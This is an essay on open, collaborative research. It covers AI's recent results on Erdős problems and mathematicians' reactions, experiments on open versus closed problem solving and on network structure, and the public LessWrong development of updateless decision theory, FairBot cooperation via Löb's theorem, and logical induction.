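Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". Tao has also stepped away from the site's community to focus on getting work done. Van Doorn remains active there. He considers the models clearly better than him at mathematics, but he enjoys simplifying and generalising their proofs, and people now write to him suggesting collaborations.

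### How far AI has come since then

Until the spring of 2026, most of the new AI solutions on the site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed c above zero, the largest possible count should stay below n^(1+c) once n is large enough.

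The model found arrangements that break this limit for some c, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

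Progress has been much faster since. In August OpenAI announced ten more advances, and on 6 October it released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and obtained 372 results, 63 per cent of them full solutions. Each took roughly three hours of computing on average, which the paper estimates would cost between $100 and $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models.

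By early December, AI had helped resolve problems across much of mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. A problem's fame is therefore no longer a good guide to whether an AI can solve it.

Large language models have found proofs of difficult statements as well as counterexamples. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, cited these proofs in August when he rejected a common early explanation of AI's success, that it excels at finding counterexamples because it can keep guessing until something works. Later data support his view. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

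Gowers had no neat alternative classification. He thought the models were not yet better than every human at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced a much bigger flood of results. Such a flood did come less than two months later. He also suggested a harder test, which was whether models would prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight.

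It is hard to say whether they have passed it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in two of OpenAI's October solutions. Sauer had used the trick in unexpected places himself, but he said the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions deeply creative. Much of human mathematics also involves reusing a known method where nobody had thought to try it.

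All these counts start with problems that somebody has already stated, so they don't measure how well AI finds the right question or definition. There is some evidence about this from a case in which AI produced an example and people recognised what was interesting about it. In October 2025, five mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to look for large values of a quantity connected with shuffling cards. Quanta Magazine reported that one of AlphaEvolve's programs became unusually short when the number of cards was a power of two. The mathematicians studied the program and discovered that the shuffles formed enormous higher-dimensional cubes, a structure they had not asked for.

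### Proofs that nobody has read

Emmanuel Kowalski could check Polymath8's first paper line by line, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge tried to get a version that people could read, but it came to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the code, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, but until they do, they can be sure that the hypothesis is true without knowing why.

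Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that this misses the main purpose of mathematics, which is understanding. He doesn't think mathematicians could leave the reasons to a machine and just ask it for answers, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If Cohn is right, a field that collects answers faster than it understands them will get worse at asking questions, which would matter most for problems where the hard part is working out what to ask.

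Defenders of AI mathematics can reply that understanding often starts with an answer. Bloom and his colleagues turned the unit distance result into a new theorem of their own within weeks, but they had a proof short enough to study.

The AI results also leave out much of what made Polymath useful to others. Polymath's participants posted failed attempts as well as successes. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The model got no result on more than 3,600 other problems, and someone who wants to try one of those can't learn much from the model's failures.

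The companies' methods may also make mathematicians more secretive. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared that using open problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics and its community. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to stop sharing promising directions. Polymath participants who posted half-formed ideas also risked being beaten to a result, but a rival would have needed the time and skill to finish the ideas.

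### Inviting AI into a Polymath

In *Polymath Plus AI* (2026), Gil Kalai, Nissan Hajaj of Google Research and the physicist Ido Kaminer instead proposed a pilot in which AI agents would join people in an open discussion of a problem. In their standard prompt, they asked each agent for a comment of three or four paragraphs, which could contain a new idea, a criticism of an earlier comment, a conjecture or a computer experiment. These instructions are close to Gowers's rules from 2009. In later stages, outside the pilot, AI would also help run the site and review contributions.

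Around the same time, Gowers proposed a Polymath project on the word problem for Artin–Tits groups, also with some AI involvement. The elements of these groups are strings of symbols, and certain strings count as equal. For example, if aba = bab, then abab = aaba, because you can replace the bab at the end of abab with aba. The word problem is to find a method that can always decide whether two strings are equal. Mathematicians have one for braid groups, the best-known Artin–Tits groups, but had not found one that works for all Artin–Tits groups.

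Kalai and his colleagues launched their first project on 5 April 2026. Neither it nor Gowers's proposal appears to have led to a published result. Their timing was awkward, because within a few months a single model could attempt thousands of problems without a discussion. A separate platform, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, plans to use AI both to contribute to discussions and to manage them, which would reduce the moderator's workload.

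Left to Solve, another open site, involves little discussion. It lists 57,410 open problems, and anyone can assign their own AI agent to one. A proof checker determines whether the agent's solution is accepted. The site also keeps a public "graveyard" of failed attempts and why they failed, so later agents can learn from them. But only 1,939 of the problems have a statement in Lean so far, and the checker can't verify solutions to the others until someone states those problems in Lean.

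Kalai announced both the AI pilot and Gowers's proposal in a post on the Polymath blog. The post has one comment, in which a reader claims to have a theory of prime numbers that makes the Riemann hypothesis obsolete and says that Lean has verified the theory.

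## Experiments on open and closed problem solving

Each Polymath project ran only once, with no comparison group working in private. Other researchers have compared ways of organising the work, mostly by giving several groups the same problem and varying what their members could see. Nearly all chose tasks where a client, the experimenter or a computer program could determine which answer was better, which limits what we can infer about conceptual problems.

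### Sharing unfinished work

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) compared two rules for sharing work. Under intermediate disclosure, people can see and reuse each other's work while it is in progress, as in Polymath. Under final disclosure, they see it only once it is finished, as with patents and journal articles.

The experiment took place on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. The 733 members who signed up didn't know what the problem would be. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by their results in earlier contests, then went down the list three people at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups. Everyone had two weeks to write a program for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. The program had to identify which gene segments had combined to form each of 100,000 sequences. Software scored every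 submission for speed and accuracy.

In the open group, members could read and copy each other's code as soon as it was submitted. Members of the closed group could see each other's scores but not the code, and could be disqualified for discussing the problem. The third group followed the closed rules for a week, then the open ones. In the table, the best program in the experiment has a score of 100.

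| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group had fewer participants, who submitted three programs each on average, compared with seven in the closed group, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. Yet the open group produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the closed group. Of the open group's 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, especially the early and high-scoring programs. Their scores tended to rise together, close to the best score so far, while individual scores in the closed group went up and down with no common pattern.

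It is less clear how much openness reduced variety. Three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as a different approach. The open group tried fewer approaches in total but more per submission, so the total may be lower partly because the group made fewer submissions. Its submissions were also more concentrated on a few approaches, which is better evidence of convergence. Those few were all among the more promising half of the approaches tried in the whole experiment.

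Each set of rules had only one group, so a lucky early program could have raised scores across the open group. The third group fell between the other two on everything in the table except the median score, which is somewhat reassuring. The prizes also differed, because although each group had $1,000 a week, the open group's top five shared only half of it, and the rest went to people whose earlier code they had credited. The open group's first prize was therefore $250 instead of $500, which may explain some of the lost effort. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that open sharing won't always produce the best result, but they expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to hold more generally.

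The automatic score made copying much more useful because anyone could see from the list which code was worth reading. Proposals for corrigibility have no automatic score. If readers instead converged on the most popular proposal or the best-known author, the field could lose variety without getting better answers.

### Asking strangers

A less demanding kind of openness is to publish the problem and let people work on it separately. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that the answer would come from astronomy. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

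*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied a modern version of this. InnoCentive, an online company, published 166 scientific problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, most of which had already tried to solve them. The median prize was $25,000. On average, about 240 people read a problem's full description and ten submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 of the problems solved, just under 30 per cent.

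Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their own field. Each extra point of distance went with an increase of about 3.3 per cent in the odds of winning. This fits the story of Harrison, but the effect is small and the evidence is weak. The analysis included only 39 winners, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

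Distance from the field probably helps because outsiders know methods that insiders haven't tried. Nearly three quarters of the winners said they had based their solution at least partly on an existing one, their own or someone else's. In one case from outside the study, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a firm's chemical engineering problem. As on MathOverflow, success often depended on finding a person who already knew something useful.

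The InnoCentive solvers couldn't see each other's entries or even find out who else was working on the problem. Their success therefore supports prize contests, which alignment researchers have also tried, more than public discussion. Before publishing a problem, the firms' scientists worked with InnoCentive's staff on a statement of two or three pages that explained how they would judge the entries. Parliament had likewise specified how accurate a method had to be. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider a clear problem and criteria for a solution essential to this way of working. Writing such a statement for a conceptual problem might be most of the research.

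### How much a larger crowd adds

A bigger audience is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem, but that doesn't mean more people should join the discussion. In *Which Size Matters?*, Tausczik, Wang and Choi (2017) separated the effect of audience size from that of the number of contributors, using 3,918 questions about big data on Stack Overflow and two related sites. They counted each question's views in its first 24 hours and the number of people who posted an answer or comment.

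The chance of getting a good answer rose until there were two contributors, then levelled off, while the total number of votes for the answers levelled off at about five. A larger audience helped even among questions with the same number of contributors. About half of its benefit came from attracting more contributors, and the researchers attribute the rest to attracting more suitable ones. But they didn't assign audiences at random, and interesting questions may attract both more readers and better answers. They also judged quality by votes and by whether the asker accepted an answer.

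Questions classed as conceptual, meaning open-ended requests for an explanation or advice, rarely got a good answer from a small audience but often got one from a large audience. For example, one asker wanted to know whether a certain statistical method can handle data whose behaviour changes over time. An expert may already know the answer to that, so the finding is weak evidence that a large audience could help with a concept that nobody has managed to define.

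Crowds can also fail to use knowledge their members have. Tausczik and Boons (2018), in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, asked 13 crowds of 30 paid online workers to choose the best of four job candidates. Each worker received only nine of the 18 test results, and some results went to only one person. The full set favoured one candidate, but two thirds of the workers received results that favoured a different one. The workers could discuss the choice on a Reddit-like forum with threads and votes.

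On average, the crowds mentioned only three or four of the 18 results. They mentioned about a fifth of the results that most members had, but only a twentieth of those that one person had. Many people counted the pluses on their own list and announced a total, so others couldn't tell whether they were counting the same strengths. People discussed which candidate to choose in 62 per cent of messages, but gave a specific test result in only 3 per cent.

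Even so, when the workers reported their group's decision at the end, the majority named the right candidate in ten of the 13 crowds. The recommendation with the most votes on the forum was right in only six. Five crowds changed their decision during the discussion, four of them from the right candidate to a wrong one. Half of the workers stayed for six minutes or less, so late arrivals could read all the earlier posts but often couldn't question their writers.

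These workers earned $1.50 plus a small bonus and had little reason to be thorough, so mathematicians or alignment researchers would probably share more. The experiment also had no comparison group working in a different way. Still, the votes went to conclusions more than evidence, even though the task had a correct answer and a bonus for finding it. The same could easily happen on a forum where nobody can check the conclusion.

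### Does fast sharing make people settle too early?

When people share everything, bad luck for some may mislead them all. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility in papers from 2007 and 2010. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a version of his model in which scientists repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is slightly better. They learn from their own results and those of the people they are connected to. Over time they tend to agree, but sometimes on the worse option.

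Suppose three doctors, Ann, Ben and Cara, know that treatment A cures half of all patients. They think a new treatment, B, cures either 60 per cent or 40 per cent. The true figure is 60. All three initially favour B, though with different confidence, so each gives it to ten patients. A cure is 1.5 times as likely if B is the better treatment, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is worse. Each doctor therefore multiplies their odds that B is better by 1.5 for every cure they hear about, and divides them by 1.5 for every failure.

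Ann is unlucky and cures only three patients. Ben and Cara cure five each. That makes 13 cures and 17 failures, so anyone who sees all the results divides their odds by 1.5 four times, or by about 5 in total. The table compares this with what happens if Ann and Cara each talk only to Ben.

| Doctor | Starting odds that B is better | Odds if everyone shares | Odds if Ann and Cara talk only to Ben |
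|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.2 to 1 | 0.24 to 1 | 0.24 to 1 |
| Ben | 2 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |
| Cara | 4 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If everyone shares their results, all three now think B is probably worse and switch to A. Treating people with A reveals nothing new about B, so they never discover their mistake. If Cara hears only from Ben, she doesn't learn about Ann's bad results and keeps using B. Suppose B then cures six of every ten patients, as expected. After two more rounds, Cara's results bring Ben's odds back to 2 to 1, and he returns to B. Two rounds later, Ann returns to B too because of Ben's results.

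Limited contact doesn't always help. Cara could have been the unlucky one. And when early results are typical, doctors who share everything learn faster. In this example, if all three doctors share everything, the chance that they all give up on B after the first round is about one in twenty. If each had treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor made this kind of criticism in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that the benefit of limited contact depends heavily on the model's parameters, and appears mainly when the community is small, there is little evidence and the options are close in quality. Similarly, *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) says that some of its simulated communities never reached a wrong consensus because of their size.

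Conceptual alignment research may well fall within the range where the danger is real, since few people do it and clear evidence is scarce. If everyone abandons an approach after a few discouraging posts, no one produces further evidence in its favour. Unlucky results can mislead the doctors in Zollman's example, but they still agree about which patients are cured. People working on corrigibility may disagree about whether a result is discouraging.

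### Conflicting experiments on networks

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested how the connections between people affect a group's success. In 256 online games, groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Each player could see where their network neighbours had drilled and how much oil they had found. Earlier simulations suggested that well-connected groups would settle for a mediocre spot, while poorly connected ones would keep looking. Mason and Watts designed the map to favour poorly connected groups, but the well-connected ones did better.

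This doesn't refute Zollman, because the two settings differ in what people can learn from a result. A doctor can give ten patients the better treatment and still get misleading results. In the oil game, players learned how much a spot would yield as soon as they drilled there, so they had no reason to abandon the best spot after a misleading result. They had to find it, and once somebody did, a well-connected group could spread the news quickly.

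Brackbill and Centola (2020) got the opposite result in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, with 180 people skilled in statistics. Participants built models to predict things such as a company's weekly sales, and received an exact score for accuracy. In each of eight trials, members of one group could see the best solutions of everyone in their group, while members of the other saw only those of four neighbours. After the first round, the average score was 69 per cent better in the fully connected groups. By the end, the less connected group had found the better solution in all eight trials, and in four of them it had found the best possible solution, which no fully connected group did.

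The rules of this experiment probably explain much of the difference. In each round, participants could copy someone's model or add or remove one variable in their own, and the software undid any change that made the score worse. Once everyone had copied the same fairly good model, they could improve it only one variable at a time and couldn't pass through a worse model to reach a better one. Both groups in a trial began with the same set of models, and their members spent the same amount of time exploring. But fairly good models spread more slowly in the less connected groups, so people there kept exploring from a wider range of models.

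*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) showed with simulations that whether well-connected groups outperform less connected ones depends on how members learn from each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution, while less connected groups do better when members copy whoever has the best one.

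In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), people can copy each other's solutions, but those with different skills can also work together on solutions that neither could find alone. Sparse networks work better when members mostly copy, and dense networks work better when they mostly collaborate. Groups that mostly copy often do worse than the same people working separately. Polymath seems closer to the collaborative case, because people built on each other's partial ideas and had few finished solutions to copy. But the model is a simulation in which every solution has a known payoff.

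A group can also vary how much its members interact over time. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had people look for the shortest route through a set of points, so each solution could be scored by its length. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but lowered the quality of the best ones. Groups that alternated between working alone and seeing each other's routes avoided most of this decline. Boudreau and Lakhani's third group, which worked privately for a week before sharing, also had the highest median score of the three, though not the best program.

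These results give some reason to question Gowers's rule against going away to do long calculations. If people worked alone for a while before posting, they might bring more varied ideas to the discussion, but colleagues would catch their mistakes later.

### Remote teams and breakthrough ideas

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu assessed work by how later researchers used it, so they didn't need an agreed score. They analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century, and counted work as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it had built on. This comes closer than any of the experiments to measuring whether an idea changed what a field worked on.

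Lin and colleagues found that teams spread across different cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. The pattern held across fields, periods and team sizes. Team members who were far apart tended to work together on later, more technical tasks, such as analysing data, and were less likely to share the work of conceiving ideas and designing the research. Lin and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to convey half-formed, unwritten knowledge at a distance.

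Conceptual work consists largely of tasks that these remote teams tended not to share. However, nobody assigned the teams at random. A scientist with a well-defined project may look for a distant specialist to run the analysis, while a vague idea is more likely to begin in conversation with a nearby colleague. That would produce the same pattern even if distance did no harm. Much of the data also predates video calls and online forums.

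The study also compares remote teams with local ones, and both usually work in private. Someone who wants to work on corrigibility but has no nearby colleagues interested in it may have to choose between a public forum and working alone.

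## Decision theory worked out on LessWrong

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose. Starting in 2009, a few members of LessWrong developed a new approach to it in public posts and comments. They began with thought experiments and an unpublished idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and arrived at definitions precise enough to prove theorems about. This work is probably the best example of informal online discussion making progress on a conceptual problem in alignment.

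### Choosing when somebody can predict you

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes by the time you choose.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them and the extra box always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only one, because that choice is good evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

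A similar disagreement arises when two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns an extra point whatever the other player does. But two identical programs in identical situations will do the same thing, so either both get 2 points or both get 1.

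People rarely meet reliable predictors or exact copies of themselves. An AI might meet both, since anyone who has its code can run it to see what it will do.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a programmer who had worked on cryptography, had been discussing related puzzles on public mailing lists since the 1990s. He started one of the lists in 1998, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Until Yudkowsky's posts changed his mind, he assumed that academic philosophers were right to recommend taking both boxes, and he tried to design a theory that would agree with them and also defect against a copy of itself.

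Yudkowsky had a theory called timeless decision theory, but he had not published it. Under this theory, roughly, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy or accurate simulation of itself. In August 2009 Dai decided there was little hope of Yudkowsky publishing it soon and posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which combined ideas from the forum with some of Dai's own. One commenter complained that people kept mentioning Yudkowsky's theory as if everyone could read it.

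Dai's main example was Counterfactual Mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong that March. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have paid if the coin had landed heads. In Dai's version, you start with $100.

| What you do after heads | Money after heads | Money after tails | Average |
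|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, it is better to be someone who would pay. Once you have seen heads, though, paying just costs you $100. An agent following causal or evidential decision theory would refuse at that point, even though it would have promised to pay if asked beforehand. An AI that followed either theory and could rewrite its own code would therefore have a reason to replace its decision theory before the toss.

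Dai treated the choice as a question about the AI's source code, which he called S. The AI receives its memories and sensory data as an input, X, and chooses an output, Y. Every program that runs S on X, including a predictor's simulation, will then get Y. The AI considers the programs it cares about, one of which may describe the whole physical universe. It works out how they would probably run for each possible Y and chooses the one with the best overall results. It never discards the possible worlds that its observations have ruled out, so after heads it still counts the $10,000 it would have received after tails.

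Six months later Dai found a flaw in the theory. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. The copy that sees 1 can consider what happens if the agent answers A to that number, but this doesn't determine what the agent answers to 2. In Dai's revised theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies an answer for every possible input. Both copies can then pick the same policy, such as "A for 1, B for 2", and each carries out its part.

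People came to call this updateless decision theory, or UDT. The agent finds the policy that is best according to its original beliefs, then does what that policy prescribes for its situation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) defines the value of a policy f as the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all possible histories E of the world, where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E.

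Dai acknowledged two large gaps. Nobody knew how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The theory also relied on what he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each choice, and nobody knew how to write one.

### Agents that decide by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, who worked as a programmer at Google, found a way to replace intuition with proof in simple cases. In August 2010 he posted *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, crediting Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov with the ideas he had built on. In his model, the world is a program that contains the agent, and the agent can read all the code. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, the world pays $1,000,000" and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. In Newcomb's problem both payoffs are easy to prove, so the agent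 takes one box.

The agent is a deterministic program, so it will take only one of the actions, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose an agent found a proof that it would not take one box. It could then prove "if I take one box, I get nothing" and decide to take both, which would make the first proof's conclusion true. Slepnev's first version avoided this by limiting the length of the proofs, but the right limit depended on the problem.

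In December 2011 he posted *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he had developed with Nesov. The agent first checks whether its formal system can prove that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately, which they called playing chicken with the universe. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof, and no such proof can lead the agent to reject an action. To check for every possible proof, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop.

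Readers checked the argument in public. One noticed that Slepnev had written "inconsistent" when he should have written "unsound", and Slepnev corrected it. In January 2012 another member posted *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (cousin_it was Slepnev's username). The post pointed out that the model can fail if payoffs may be any real number, because even with an oracle the agent can't always tell which of two payoffs is larger. It also proposed a different algorithm.

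But some of the research was already happening out of public view. Slepnev's August 2010 post began as an email to a private mailing list on decision theory, and Nesov had worked out the chicken rule months before it appeared on LessWrong. When a reader suggested two other ways to rule out silly proofs, Slepnev replied that people on the list had already proposed both, and congratulated the reader on finding them so quickly. The reader was evidently able to contribute, and might have saved the effort if the list had been public.

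### How two FairBots cooperate

Academics had already studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two such programs form what he called a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Other researchers extended his results to many more games.

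These programs cooperate with very few opponents. If somebody changes a variable name in one copy, the two programs defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve this, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

Slepnev proposed using proofs instead. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he described two programs that each search for a proof that they will return the same value. He thought they would cooperate, but he had studied the relevant logic for only four days, so he posted his tentative proof hoping others would fix any mistakes. Commenters worked through the steps, questioned the limits on proof length and tried to generalise the result.

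The program that became best known, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy", and let □F mean "F has a proof". Because the two programs are identical, each looks for a proof of F, so F ↔ □F. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible, since the programs cooperate if a proof exists and defect if it doesn't.

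Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles the question. It states that if a formal system can prove □F → F, then it can prove F. So a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove □F → F for every statement F, only for those it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □F → F sounds like the harmless claim that F is true if it can be proved. FairBot's code guarantees □F → F, and the proof then goes as follows.

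1. Construct a statement L that means "if L has a proof, then F is true". Logicians have a standard way to build statements that refer to themselves, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own code.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "L has a proof". Combining this with L gives a proof of F.
3. If F has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so F is true.
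4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L has a proof, F is true. This is exactly what L states, so the argument so far is a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 4 shows that F is true. The system can carry out all these steps itself, so FairBot can find a proof of F, and both copies cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A and B be the statements that the first and the second cooperate. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, so each program finds the proof it needs and both cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies "A and B". The programs could even be written in different programming languages.

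FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the formal system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with every program, even though it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and point out that nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

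Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. This second proof has to assume that arithmetic is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but if arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof, including that one.

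| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with different code | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The academics had supplied the setting, the first cooperating programs and the theorem, and the LessWrong group found a way for different programs to cooperate safely. Slepnev had proved the FairBot result in an unpublished draft. Six people developed the paper around it at an April 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. Two of them wrote software to check the results.

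They did not find a program that is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards bad behaviour, such as one that cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. The original proof also allows programs to search for proofs without limit. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version of the paper in 2019.

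Other researchers still use FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how such programs do against one another, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a new write-up of the derivation. In practice, people often use a cruder method. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament where many entrants checked whether the opponent's text, read by itself, meant "I will cooperate with you". He didn't think this quite made sense, but thought it could be better than nothing when a program has little computing power.

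### Logical induction

An agent that has to act before it can find a proof needs probabilities for mathematical claims. Dai had left the job of assigning them to his "mathematical intuition subroutine". Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the theory requires a perfectly rational agent to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

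In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent and its negation 40 per cent, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, knowing that one of them will pay $1. If the agent kept making mistakes like this, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

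Under their criterion, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Many other desirable properties follow. For example, the agent must eventually assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, unless there is a fast way to predict the digit. If the agent kept selling $1 bets on such claims for 5 cents, a trader could keep buying them and would win about one time in ten.

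The team found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. It also doesn't select which questions to work on, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant writes that he made his first LessWrong post in June 2013, while thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. That December he described a proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and already had a better proposal. They formed a local research group and worked on it for months, but eventually gave up on Garrabrant's approach.

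In 2015 Garrabrant began working for MIRI. By then he had one algorithm that gave sensible odds for claims that look random and another whose probabilities became consistent in the long run, and he spent most of a year trying to get both properties in one algorithm. In February 2016, while walking to work, he realised that an agent has both if no gambler can beat its prices. He told his colleagues, and that day he and Jessica Taylor showed that such prices exist. The team spent another six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they weren't sure whether to publish it.

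LessWrong contributed mainly by bringing Garrabrant and Demski together, although they met at a local event, not in a comment thread. The decisive idea came from a full-time researcher who could discuss it with colleagues the same day. This resembles Lin and colleagues' finding that teams in one place produce more of the disruptive work.

### Did other people build on it?

In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson told readers of his computer science blog that the paper addressed a question they had raised repeatedly. In 2017 the team published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A LessWrong commenter thought the team should also have mentioned defensive forecasting, a statistical method, as a forerunner.

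The main dispute was about whether the results were useful. One LessWrong member thought the team had "nailed the solution to a legitimately important open problem", but that it didn't seem to be the kind of solution that could lead to further progress. Another said that decision theory that ignores the amount of computation required is like vehicle design that ignores drag. He pointed out that people build neural networks without using such idealised theories.

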